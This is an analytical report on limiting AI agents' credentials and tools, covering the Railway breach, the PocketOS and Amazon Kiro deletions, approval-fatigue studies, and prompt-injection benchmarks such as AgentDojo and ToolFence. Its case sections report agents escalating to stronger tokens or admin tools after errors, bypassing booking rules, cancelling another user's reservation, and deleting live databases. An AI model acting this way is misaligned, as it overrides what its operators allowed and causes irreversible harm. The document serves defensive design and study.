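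A credential can limit which resources a program can reach and which actions it can take on them. Railway's project tokens limit the resources, but Railway's documentation doesn't describe any limit on actions. Akamai separates actions only coarsely. Its `volumes:read_write` permission includes deletion, so a program that needs write access to volumes for another purpose can also delete them.

These limits work only if every service checks them. In October 2026, attackers took a credential from one of Railway's build servers, which turn customers' code into running programs. Railway intended the credential only for completing builds, but an internal scheduling system accepted it as a trusted client (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026, *Incident Report*). The attackers used it to read records of other builds, including some of the secrets in them, and to copy Railway's own code. This was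 one step in a breach that exposed stored secrets from up to about 100,000 customer workspaces. The build records also held GitHub tokens, but each gave read-only access to a single code repository.

Agents can also exploit a missing check. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* describes an August 2026 test by the security company Aikido, in which an agent running on Opus 4.6 used a simulated gym's booking system. In nine of ten runs, the agent got around the limit on how early members could book. In two runs, it also cancelled another member's reservation, because the system did not check whose reservation it was. A token tied to the right member does not prevent this unless the service checks that the booking belongs to that member.

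The token that PocketOS's agent found was long-lived, whereas Railway's OAuth access tokens expire after an hour. If the token had expired an hour after Crane last used it, it would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it.

A short lifetime gives less protection against a thief who can steal replacements. In the October breach, the attackers broke in at 07:28, an alert reached an engineer at 13:58, and Railway replaced the build credential at 17:28, ten hours after the break-in. If the credential had expired every hour, the attackers would have needed a new copy each time, but might have been able to take it from the same server. An app that must work for more than an hour also needs a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. If the app saves the refresh token in a file, the agent may find that instead.

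**Authority that names both the user and the agent.** Suppose that customer 2207 signs in to the shop and opens a chat about a broken kettle. The harness sends the shop's token service two things: proof that it is the refund agent and proof that the customer has signed in. The token service checks that this agent may act for customers, then issues a token with this content:

```
{
  "sub": "customer-2207",
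  "act": { "sub": "refund-agent" },
  "aud": "refund-service",
  "scope": "refunds:create",
  "exp": 1796136300
}
```

The first line names the customer, and the second names the agent acting on the customer's behalf. The `aud` field names the only service that should accept the token, a check that Railway's scheduling system lacked. The last field encodes the expiry time, 14:45 UTC on 1 December 2026. The token service signs the token so that nobody can alter it.

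If the token named only the customer, the log would look as though customer 2207 had issued the refund. If it named only the agent, the refund service could not check whose orders the agent was allowed to refund. The harness would need similar tokens for the order database and the email service.

The refund agent can't read its keys, because the harness keeps them out of the model's input and none of the agent's three tools can open files on the server. A coding agent is harder to restrict, since it usually runs commands with the same access to files as its user. The company can run it in an isolated environment that contains the project's code but no keys. A program outside that environment then adds the key to the agent's requests and sends them on. The agent can still use the key through that program, so the program has to refuse requests that the task doesn't need.

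The PocketOS incident shows why companies should both narrow an agent's token and keep other secrets out of its reach. The agent began searching for a token after it ran into a credential problem. A narrower token will cause more of an agent's requests to fail, and each failure may lead the agent to look for a stronger token. Narrowing one token while leaving another in a nearby file could therefore make such searches more common.

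### A broad and a narrow permission set for the refund agent

The broad set in this table is what the shop would get from one administrator key. The narrow set covers a single conversation.

| | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | `shop-admin`, shared with the website and warehouse | `refund-agent`, acting for customer 2207 |
| Orders | Read, change or delete any order | Read customer 2207's orders |
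| Refunds | Any order, any amount | One refund on customer 2207's orders, up to the price paid and never over $100 |
| Email | Any address | The address on customer 2207's account |
| Lifetime | No expiry | 15 minutes, renewable while the chat is open |

Suppose the customer means order 7316 but the model requests order 7361, which belongs to someone else. With the broad set of permissions, the database returns that person's name and address, and the agent may refund the wrong person. With the narrow set, the database rejects the request, and the agent has to ask for the order number again.

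If a customer's message tricks the model into trying to email out a list of recent buyers, the broad set allows it to read and send the list, while the narrow set allows neither.

The difference is greatest if a key leaks. Someone who copies the broad key can refund or delete every order until the shop notices, and cancelling the key also shuts down the website and the warehouse program. Someone who copies the narrow tokens has 15 minutes to read one customer's orders, email that customer and refund them at most $100.

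Release 14 falls between the two because its keys limit what the agent can do but not which customers' orders it can reach. The limits on its actions already rule out the worst outcomes, and the narrow set mainly adds protection for other customers' data.

Neither set prevents a mistake within the agent's permissions, such as a $38 refund for a kettle that was never broken. The narrow set also doesn't reduce the worst case of $80,000 in two hours, because each conversation would still come with a new token good for one refund. The shop would need a limit across all conversations to reduce that figure.

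### Standards for agent identity

OAuth already has most of what the refund agent needs. A 2020 extension called token exchange defines how the harness exchanges two proofs for one token, and it defines the `act` field that names the agent. A 2023 extension lets a token carry details such as a maximum amount, whereas an ordinary OAuth scope is only a label like `refunds:create`. The shop can use these extensions only if its suppliers support them.

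OAuth's consent process fits agents less well. A person who connects a calendar app knows roughly what the app will do, because its programmers decided that in advance. An agent chooses its actions later, partly in response to text the user has never seen. A draft submitted in 2025 to the IETF, the body that maintains OAuth, would have the user approve a particular agent by name. That would make it clearer which agent is acting, but the user would still have to approve a general level of access without knowing which actions will follow. The draft is only a proposal, and companies have no obligation to adopt it.

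The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect agents to outside tools, and its authorization rules build on OAuth. For example, when an agent's software first connects to Railway's MCP server without a token, the server refuses and points it to a document that explains where to get one. The software registers itself and opens a browser, where the user signs in and selects the workspaces or projects to share. A check called PKCE prevents anyone who intercepts the browser's reply from exchanging it for a token. The user can later withdraw access in the account settings, but an access token already issued can keep working for up to an hour.

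Since June 2025, MCP's rules have also required the agent's software to state which server a token is for, and servers to reject tokens meant for other servers. But authorization is optional in MCP, and each service decides what its permissions cover. An agent can also misuse a permitted tool, just as the refund agent can pay a false claim with `issue_refund`. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in writing that, because Railway's MCP server has a fixed set of tools, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue".

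NIST had only begun working on agent identity by early 2026. In February it published a concept paper proposing a project to demonstrate how companies could use existing standards to identify agents and control their access. It invited comments until April. The paper contained no requirements for the shop to comply with.

### Costs, and platforms without narrow tokens

Setting up the narrow set of credentials takes work. The shop needs a token service, customers who sign in before they chat, and three services that check each token properly. Someone also has to update the permissions whenever the agent gets a new task. The keys in release 14 take much less work. If the supplier offers the settings, an administrator can make a key read-only, cap its refunds and set an expiry date without building anything. It makes sense for a small company to start with those keys.

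Narrow permissions also block some legitimate requests. A customer may ask about a present that her husband ordered from his own account, but the agent's token only covers her orders. The shop can pass such cases to an employee, but if there are many, it will be tempted to widen the token for everyone. Counting refusals by type would show which permission is missing.

Expiry dates can interrupt work too. If nobody replaces the refunds key before 31 December, refunds stop that day. But a shop that replaces its keys every month will be better prepared for an emergency like that of 21 October 2026, when Railway cancelled every user session and token at once.

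Some platforms don't let customers limit credentials as narrowly as they need. The database company Prisma warns that anyone with a connection string for its Postgres service can read and write the whole database (Datta, 2026, *Railway's security incident*). Customers cannot make the credential read-only or restrict it to certain tables. Creating a new connection string does not disable the old one, so a customer who replaces a leaked string must also revoke it. Railway's customers have also asked for narrower tokens. One of them, in a forum thread started by mariocodesforfun, wanted a read-only token for AI agents. More suppliers may add such limits. In November 2026, ngrok, whose service makes programs on private computers reachable over the internet, introduced tokens with fine-grained permissions for its API and MCP server (Ren, 2026, *Introducing fine-grained access tokens for ngrok*).

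If a supplier doesn't offer tokens with narrow permissions, a company can restrict access itself. PocketOS could have kept its Railway token on a separate server, in a small program that accepted only two requests, "add domain" and "remove domain". The agent would have had a key to that program but not to Railway. Such a program takes time to write and maintain, and attackers may target it because it holds the powerful token. But a company can thoroughly test two permitted requests, which it can't do for every request an agent might send to Railway's API.

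## Amazon in 2025 and 2026: agents with their operators' permissions, and limits on damage

PocketOS's agent had to search for a token that could delete a database. A coding agent at Amazon reportedly had that kind of power from the start, because it worked with the permissions of the engineer who ran it. Amazon and the Financial Times disagree more about whether the agent was to blame for the outage that followed than about how far a single mistake should be able to spread.

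### The Cost Explorer interruption

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which AWS customers use to track their cloud spending, failed in one AWS region (a group of data centres that runs its own copy of Amazon's services). The Financial Times reported the cause in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the report, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to the system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the whole setup on which the service ran, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

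The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators and gave the tools the same permissions as those operators. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires.

Amazon replied on 20 February that the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. It stressed that the event affected one service in one of 39 regions and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

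The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon called the event brief but gave no duration, and TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which fits the report that the agent inherited the engineer's permissions. The clearest factual dispute is over a second outage, which the newspaper linked to Amazon Q Developer. Amazon denied that this outage had affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

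Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default. If so, either the engineer saw the request to delete and approved it, or someone had let the agent proceed without asking. Amazon did not say which happened.

### The retail outages of March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several outages in one week. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note for a meeting of retail engineers on 10 March. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to Fortune (2026), CNBC reported that the reference to AI disappeared from the note before the meeting.

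NDTV reports figures for two of the outages from internal documents that Business Insider saw. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. Amazon's AI tool Q was one of the triggers of this outage. On 5 March, an engineering team released a change without the formal documentation and approval process, and Amazon lost 6.3 million orders.

Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. But Amazon conceded that its systems had let an engineering team's error "have broader impact than it should have".

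By these figures, Amazon lost more than 50 times as many orders in the 5 March outage as in the one linked to Q, and the reported cause of the 5 March outage was a skipped approval. AI therefore explains little of that week's losses. However, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the trend described in the briefing note went back to the third quarter of 2025. Amazon's reply covers only one week's outages, so it does not settle whether AI-assisted changes had been causing more incidents since that quarter.

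Accounts of Amazon's response also differ. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied this. NDTV describes a 90-day "code safety reset", under which engineers need two reviewers for changes to about 335 critical systems. As reported, that rule applies to changes made with or without AI, so it is compatible with Amazon's denial.

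### Why "user error" and "agent error" can both be right

In the Financial Times' account, the December outage happened because an agent chose to delete the environment, its role allowed the deletion, and no second person had to approve it. Changing any one of these would probably have prevented the outage. The labels "agent error" and "user error" can both apply, since the first describes the choice and the second describes the role, but they suggest different fixes. A more careful model would make such a deletion less likely under any role, while a narrower role would block it whatever the model did.

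Amazon is right that a person or a script could have misused the same role, but that does not make misuse equally likely. A script deletes an environment only if a programmer wrote that step, and an engineer may have a dangerous permission for years without being tempted to use it. An agent works out its steps for each task, so it may use any permission it has. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence", but its statements include no evidence that engineers with the same role make destructive changes as often as agents do. The two incidents in the Financial Times' report are also too few to establish that agents make more mistakes than people.

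*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study for the security company Cyera, recommends the common rule that an agent should never have more access than its user. That rule would not have helped here because, by the Financial Times' account, Kiro had exactly the engineer's permissions. The rule allows the agent every permission the user has, including those the task does not need. An engineer who occasionally has to delete an environment should be able to keep that permission without giving it to an agent that is repairing a small fault.

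Narrower agent permissions would not have prevented the error involving the outdated wiki, because a person made the change. Amazon could have caught the error by reviewing the change, or contained it by limiting how many customers the change reached at once.

### How production services contain mistakes

Operators of large services assume that some faulty changes will get through, so they limit how much of the service each one can affect. The online shop can adapt these methods for its refund agent.

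| Method | What it does | For the refund agent | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate environments | Keeps tests away from live data | New releases use invented orders and a test payment account | The test system holds a live key |
| Regional isolation | Keeps a fault in one region | Each country's shop has its own key and refund limits | One key or change reaches every country |
| Second-person approval | Requires consent from someone other than the requester | An employee approves refunds over $50 | The employee approves without reading |
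| Caps on rate and amount | Refuses requests above a limit | $50 a refund, 200 refunds an hour | The harm is not one the cap counts |
| Automatic stop | Halts work when a measurement looks wrong | Refunds pause at three times their usual rate | The fault looks like normal business |
| Offline backup | Keeps a copy that live credentials cannot reach | A nightly copy of orders goes to a separate account | Nobody can restore the copy |

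In July 2026, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website, and the agent erased its data. Antipov (2026) recounts the case from the developer's Reddit post in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, whose title quotes the agent's message that the database was destroyed and that it was to blame. The agent had run a command to compare two versions of the database's structure. The command needs a spare database that it can empty and rebuild, but the agent gave it the address of the live one. This reset all 22 tables, and backups restored only part of the data. As at PocketOS, a separate test system would have helped only if the agent had no way to reach the live one.

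Regional isolation may explain why the Cost Explorer outage stayed small, although Amazon did not say what confined it to one region. Isolation protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials are also limited to one region, because an agent that can sign in to all 39 regions can repeat the same mistake in each.

Backups matter whether an agent or a person makes the mistake. The finished edit of a Swedish reality series was deleted from a production company's server, and a backup also failed. The raw footage survived, but editors had to cut the series again, which delayed it until 2027. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed human error, with no AI involved. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, had reported in October 2026 that an AI agent deleted the edit, according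 to Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*.

An automatic stop is most useful when an agent repeats itself faster than anyone can notice. Halamish and Tokarev describe a coding agent that kept retrying a failed task and spent $4,200 in three hours because nothing stopped it. At that rate, a $100 budget would have stopped it in about four minutes. The harness has to enforce the budget because a model stuck in a loop may not detect it.

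### The refund agent's worst case

Release 14 could lose up to $80,000 before anyone stopped it. Suppose the shop now lowers the cap to $50 a refund, allows 200 refunds an hour across all conversations and makes sure that it can stop a fault within 30 minutes. The worst case becomes:

$50 × 200 refunds an hour × 0.5 hours = $5,000

Each limit matters because the others multiply it. The next table removes one at a time.

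| Limit removed | What happens | Calculation | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All three limits hold | 100 × $50 | $5,000 |
| $50 a refund | The agent refunds the shop's dearest item, at $2,000, each time | 100 × $2,000 | $200,000 |
| 200 refunds an hour | A fault in the harness sends ten requests a second | 18,000 × $50 | $900,000 |
| Stop within 30 minutes | Nobody looks from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday | 63 × 200 × $50 | $630,000 |

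The second row assumes that the refund service still checks the price of the item. Without that check, a single request could be for any amount.

The $5,000 figure also depends on how the service counts to 200. If it only refuses the 201st refund in any 60 minutes, a fault can use the whole allowance in the first few minutes and pay out $10,000. If the count resets on the hour, a fault that starts at 1:45 can make 200 refunds before 2:00 and 200 more by 2:15, for a total of $20,000. To keep the total at $5,000, the service has to allow no more than one refund every 18 seconds. The shop's servers also have to share one counter, because four servers that each allow 200 refunds an hour would allow 800 in total.

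An agent can get around the cap on refund amounts even when the code has no faults. If a customer claims $150, the agent may issue three $50 refunds to cover the claim. The service should therefore add up all refunds on the same order and compare the total with the cap.

The 30 minutes is the least certain of the three numbers because it depends on people. It might consist of ten minutes before an alert, fifteen for an employee to confirm the fault and five to disable the refunds key. The shop can measure the actual time only by rehearsing, including at weekends. It can also set a daily refund budget, which works even when nobody is watching. If it normally refunds about $20,000 a day, a budget of $30,000 would cut the weekend loss from $630,000 to at most $120,000, since the weekend spans parts of four calendar days.

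Amazon's outage of 5 March lasted nearly six hours, and the company lost 6.3 million orders, or roughly a million an hour. If the losses were evenly spread, ending the outage half an hour sooner would have saved about half a million orders.

Caps can also delay valid claims. After a faulty batch of kettles, more than 200 customers may have valid claims in the same hour, and some will have to wait. The shop should set the limit based on its busiest past hours and let an employee raise it for a fixed time. The $5,000 figure also excludes harm that the caps do not measure, such as an email that reveals another customer's address.

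### Why a rollback cannot recall an email

The shop can restore an old system prompt because it keeps every version. The database usually keeps only the current record of each order, so the shop needs a copy from before the deletion to restore a deleted order. The shop has no authority to delete a sent email from the customer's mail server. It can send a correction, but the customer may already have read the first message.

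Refunds are easier to repair because the shop still has a record of each payment and can ask for the money back, though some customers will not return it.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports of coding agents that misused access to files. Among the reports that recorded whether the harm could be repaired, 40% described a permanent loss, 29% a recovery that took substantial effort and 31% an easy recovery. People may be more likely to report a loss they cannot repair, so permanent losses probably make up a smaller share of all such mistakes. One of the permanent effects was a leaked credential, which the researchers write "cannot be unread". A company can replace a credential to make the leaked copy useless, but it can't do the same for a customer's home address.

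Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, such as deleted files, the agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the changes looked to the agents like part of the job, but the user could still reject them. This works for files on one computer, but not for payments, because a payment company acts on a request as soon as it arrives.

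### Whether people read what they approve

Amazon responded to the December incident by adding a second reviewer, and the shop could have an employee approve every refund above $50. Approval prevents harm only if the approver notices bad requests, and measurements of people who supervise agents suggest that they often miss them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. This rate alone does not show that users are careless, because most requests are safe. If one request in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%.

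Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated reviewer, a model that checks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands. Testers caught only six that the reviewer missed. Together they would have stopped 943, so human review would have added less than one percentage point.

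Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated reviewer the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk. But low stakes can't easily explain the decline during a session, because the stakes were the same throughout. Anthropic still recommends manual review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

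People did better in a smaller experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 attempted actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action allowed 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the seven unrequested ones. The 40% falls to 32% without a fairly harmless call to the airport, which most of them allowed. Twelve of the 34 let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet.

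Yan's participants may have caught more because they saw only 18 requests, each in plain language with the data, recipient or amount involved. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. Yan also let a separate group set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This did little good because most people put the decision off. The group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions the agent asked them about.

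An approver can also miss the danger in a request. In the July case, the command's name, `prisma migrate diff`, suggests a comparison, and an approver would have had to read its settings to see that it would empty the live database. A plan may be easier to judge. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. Some plans will have been rejected for reasons unrelated to safety, but "delete and recreate the environment" would stand out more in a short plan than among a hundred commands.

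*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than trust in the agent. Peer review faces similar pressure. In a survey of 1,100 developers cited by TechTarget and conducted by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it.

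Some users stop approving individual actions and watch the agent instead. According to Anthropic figures quoted by Resilient Cyber, new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions' experience do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. Watching can catch an agent that is slowly going wrong, but it may not prevent damage as fast as the loss of PocketOS's database, which took nine seconds.

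A company can make approvals more meaningful by asking for fewer of them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much harm they could do. The harness always blocks the most dangerous actions, allows harmless ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. The refund agent could read the customer's order and pay up to $50 within its caps without approval, but it could never delete an order. An employee would see only the larger claims, along with the price paid and any earlier refunds.

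The shop can also test its approvers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting wrong but harmless proposals and blocking them from taking effect. The shop might add a $180 refund for a $38 kettle to an employee's queue. If employees catch 8 of 20 such requests, approval stops about 40% of these errors, and the caps have to limit the damage from the rest.

### What incident counts can show

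Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. They used a Claude model to sort them, checked the results by hand and confirmed 344 cases of damage relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an agent did harm without any outside attacker. They counted 27 cases from January to November 2025, and the number rose sharply from December.

The 188 cases are little help in estimating how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many agents were running. The share with a reported incident would be about 1.9% if there were 10,000 agents and about 0.02% if there were a million. The rise could come from more agents, more reporting or more failures per agent. Cyera also sells security products, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

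Some details in the study are also doubtful. It counts 188 incidents, but its categories add up to 218, and Halamish and Tokarev do not explain the difference. They repeat the Financial Times' account of AWS without mentioning Amazon's denial. They also write that PocketOS permanently lost some data, although Railway had apparently recovered all of it a month earlier.

Other collections have the same limit. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) warns that its counts cannot be used to estimate how common incidents are or how well controls work, partly because people seldom report a control that worked. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six steps before an incident enters a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it, and the report has to be picked up by the database and judged relevant. If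 half of the remaining incidents passed each step, the database would contain one in 64. Dramatic failures are more likely to reach the database, which may be one reason deletion and destroyed code make up 65 of the 137 cases that Halamish and Tokarev class as real-world damage.

Mistakes can also inflate incident counts. A database that included Aftonbladet's story about the deleted series but not TV4's denial would list an agent incident that, according to TV4, never happened.

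Collections of incidents are better evidence of how agents fail than of how often they fail. One well-documented deletion is enough to show that a gap exists, and a company can check whether it has the same gap. To learn how often its own agent makes mistakes, the shop has to count successes as well as failures. It could pick 500 of last month's refunds at random and have an employee check each one. If five were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.3% to 2.3%.

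## Tool allowlists under test: which restrictions hold and what they cost

In 2026, several groups ran experiments on restricting the tools that agents may use. They counted every run, so their results show how often agents overstepped and how often a control stopped them, which collections of incidents can't show. When an attacker tried to misdirect the agent, enforced restrictions stopped far more harmful calls than written instructions did, but crude restrictions also stopped a good deal of ordinary work.

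### How an allowlist works

With an allowlist, the harness runs a tool call only if a rule permits it, so a tool that nobody considered stays unavailable. An administrator using a blocklist, which names the forbidden tools, would have to think of every dangerous one in advance.

The check also has to happen outside the model, since the model may not follow a rule in its system prompt. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, concludes that instructions and training can reduce how often a model proposes forbidden actions but can't replace an outside check. It recommends checking before every call, because permission granted once, at the start of a conversation, would also cover calls that nobody foresaw.

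Surapani and colleagues divide least privilege into levels. For the refund agent, four of them matter:

| Level | Question | Rule for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Which tools does the harness show the model? | `read_order`, `issue_refund` and `send_email` |
| Current step | Which of them may run now? | `issue_refund` only after `read_order` has returned the order |
| Arguments | Which values may a call contain? | Refunds go to the card that paid, for no more than the price paid |
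| Returned data | How much of the result reaches the model? | Items, prices and delivery status, but no card details |

A fifth level concerns agents that pass work to other agents, which should receive only the access that their part of the task needs.

A list of tool names covers only the first row. Suppose `issue_refund` takes an order number, an amount and an account to pay. A customer wants $38 back for a broken kettle, but misleading text in the order's notes leads the model to name someone else's account:

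```
issue_refund(order=7316, amount=38, pay_to="original card")
issue_refund(order=7316, amount=50, pay_to="another account")
```

Both calls use a permitted tool, so a list of tool names allows both. The shop's $50 cap limits the amount of the second call but not who receives the money. A rule that checks whether `pay_to` matches the card that paid would block that call, because it names a different account. Better still, the shop could remove `pay_to` from the tool and have the refund service always pay the original card, so that the model could not name another account.

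The best place for a check depends on the information it needs. The harness has access to what the customer asked for, but an agent with another route to the service can bypass it, as PocketOS's agent did when it called Railway's API directly. The refund service is harder to bypass, but it usually receives only a credential and a request. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in several places. The shop's harness could check that the customer has asked for a refund, and the refund service could check the card and the price.

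### How often agents use more access than they need

Allowlists would matter less if agents chose the least powerful suitable tool by themselves. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 simulated tasks and eleven models. For each task the agent had six tools, any of which could do the job. Three had limited access, and three had more, such as an administrator's override. The first call to a limited tool returned a temporary error, but a second call to the same tool succeeded. The more powerful tools worked the first time.

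Six of the eleven models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of the tasks while they still had a limited one to try. The rates ranged from under 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in 5 tasks, after trying one limited tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. In one example, a small Qwen model had to enrol a student in a biology course. When the ordinary enrolment tool was briefly unavailable, it switched to an administrative tool that bypassed the enrolment rules.

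These rates probably overstate what a company would see on a normal day, because Yang and colleagues made every limited tool fail once. They are more relevant to an outage, when many agents receive errors at the same time.

Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce their unnecessary use of powerful tools. It cut one Qwen model's score for carrying out harmful requests from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The tool-use tasks were harmless, so refusal training would not necessarily affect them. A system prompt that told agents to prefer limited tools and retry them reduced unnecessary use somewhat, but less after a tool had failed.

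Training aimed at this specific habit worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0% while barely changing its scores on general knowledge and maths. But the training used the same pattern of errors as the test, so the model may partly have learned that a second attempt always works. If the shop leaves powerful tools off the list, the rate is zero for any model, but some tasks will then fail when the limited tools really are broken.

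An agent can also overstep by reading data that nobody asked for. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 720 requests in areas such as banking and healthcare, with six tools for each area. It compared the tools each agent called with the smallest set that the request's wording required. On average, the agents called 1.72 times as many tools as they needed. They called almost no extra tools when requests were precise, but about 2.7 times the necessary number when requests were vague.

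The standard is so strict that for "Give me an update on my finances", only the checking account balance counts as necessary, though many customers would also want to see their savings. People judged 340 of the extra calls and considered 71% unwanted, 17% neutral and 12% wanted.

### What a written permission list can do

Zhang and colleagues then tried five system prompt instructions. In this table, a first figure of 1.00 would mean that an agent called as many tools as it needed, but not necessarily the right ones.

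| Instruction | Tools called per tool needed | Share of needed tools called |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.72 | 93% |
| Use only the tools on this list | 0.96 | 95% |
| Do only what the user explicitly requests | 1.42 | 89% |
| Access the minimum data necessary | 1.18 | 86% |
| State what the user is asking for, then act | 1.74 | 96% |
| Ask a question if the request is ambiguous | 1.09 | 74% |

Given the written list, the agents almost never used an unlisted tool. However, Zhang and colleagues had worked out the answers beforehand, so each list contained exactly the tools that the request required. When they added unnecessary tools to the lists, the agents' extra calls rose roughly in proportion. The results are a good reason to write a clear list, because they show that models tend to follow one in ordinary use. But the experiment included no attacks, so it doesn't show that models would follow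 the list when other text contains conflicting instructions.

The last instruction is probably better than its score suggests. The test had no user to answer questions, so an agent that asked one called no tools.

Zhang and colleagues also had agents check their own plans. The agent listed the calls it intended to make, pointed to the words in the request that justified each one and dropped any call it could not justify. For four models on the less precise requests, this reduced unnecessary access to personal data by 43%, while the share of needed tools called fell from 94% to 89%. When the agents gave reasons but did not have to drop anything, unnecessary access rose by 9%. A company that grants access whenever an agent can give a reason should therefore not expect much protection.

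### Enforced restrictions under attack

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) tested a system that writes a new set of permissions for each task and enforces them outside the agent. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to a company called BillPay. Before the agent starts, a separate model reads the request and a trusted set of tool definitions, but no emails or web pages. It writes a permission for one `send_money` call with that recipient and amount. An ordinary program then compares every call with the permission. If the agent later reads an email that names another recipient and tries to pay them, the program blocks the payment.

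A permission can also require a value to come from a particular source, such as a bill that the user told the agent to read. If the task needs a step that the permissions leave out, another model reviews the proposed step and can add it.

Li and colleagues compared this system with other defences on several benchmarks. AgentDojo places misleading instructions in the data that an agent reads, and AgentLAB spreads them over many records in a long task. These are the results for the model Qwen3-max:

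| Defence | Successful attacks, AgentDojo | Successful attacks, AgentLAB | Tasks completed without an attack, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 76.3% | 66.3% |
| Reminding the model of the user's request | 9.6% | 72.1% | 64.2% |
| Tool Filter, which restricts the available tools | 1.5% | 40.4% | 48.3% |
| CaMeL, which keeps outside data from changing the plan | 0.0% | 35.2% | 43.1% |
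| ToolFence | 0.0% | 29.4% | 64.3% |

The reminder and ToolFence each lowered success on ordinary tasks by about two percentage points. The reminder stopped roughly half of the AgentDojo attacks, and ToolFence stopped all of them. Tool Filter, which restricts the available tools, also stopped most attacks but lowered task success by 18 points. It was less effective against attacks that used a permitted tool but changed its arguments, as in the refund example.

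In another test, on the ASB benchmark with Llama 3.3, attacks succeeded 45.4% of the time with no defence and 5.1% with ToolFence. When Li and colleagues removed ToolFence's argument checks, the rate rose to 24.0%. The agent completed about as many tasks with the argument checks as without them.

Li and colleagues also tested the rules on 285 unauthorised calls. A rule that checked only the tool's name let 254 of them through. When further rules limited where a value could come from, when a call could happen and how many times, five got through. They had added many of these calls to test the rules on timing and repetition, so the figures don't show how common each kind of misuse is.

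The five remaining calls came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. Checking the number's source could not help, because the user had supplied it. The shop has an advantage here because its payment records show which card paid for an order, whatever the customer writes.

The attacks that succeeded on AgentLAB are harder to prevent. They made harmful steps look like a normal part of the job, and the reviewing model sometimes approved permissions that were too broad. ToolFence also slows the agent down, from an average of 6.3 seconds to 10.3 seconds in 200 AgentDojo runs, though CaMeL took 81.7 seconds.

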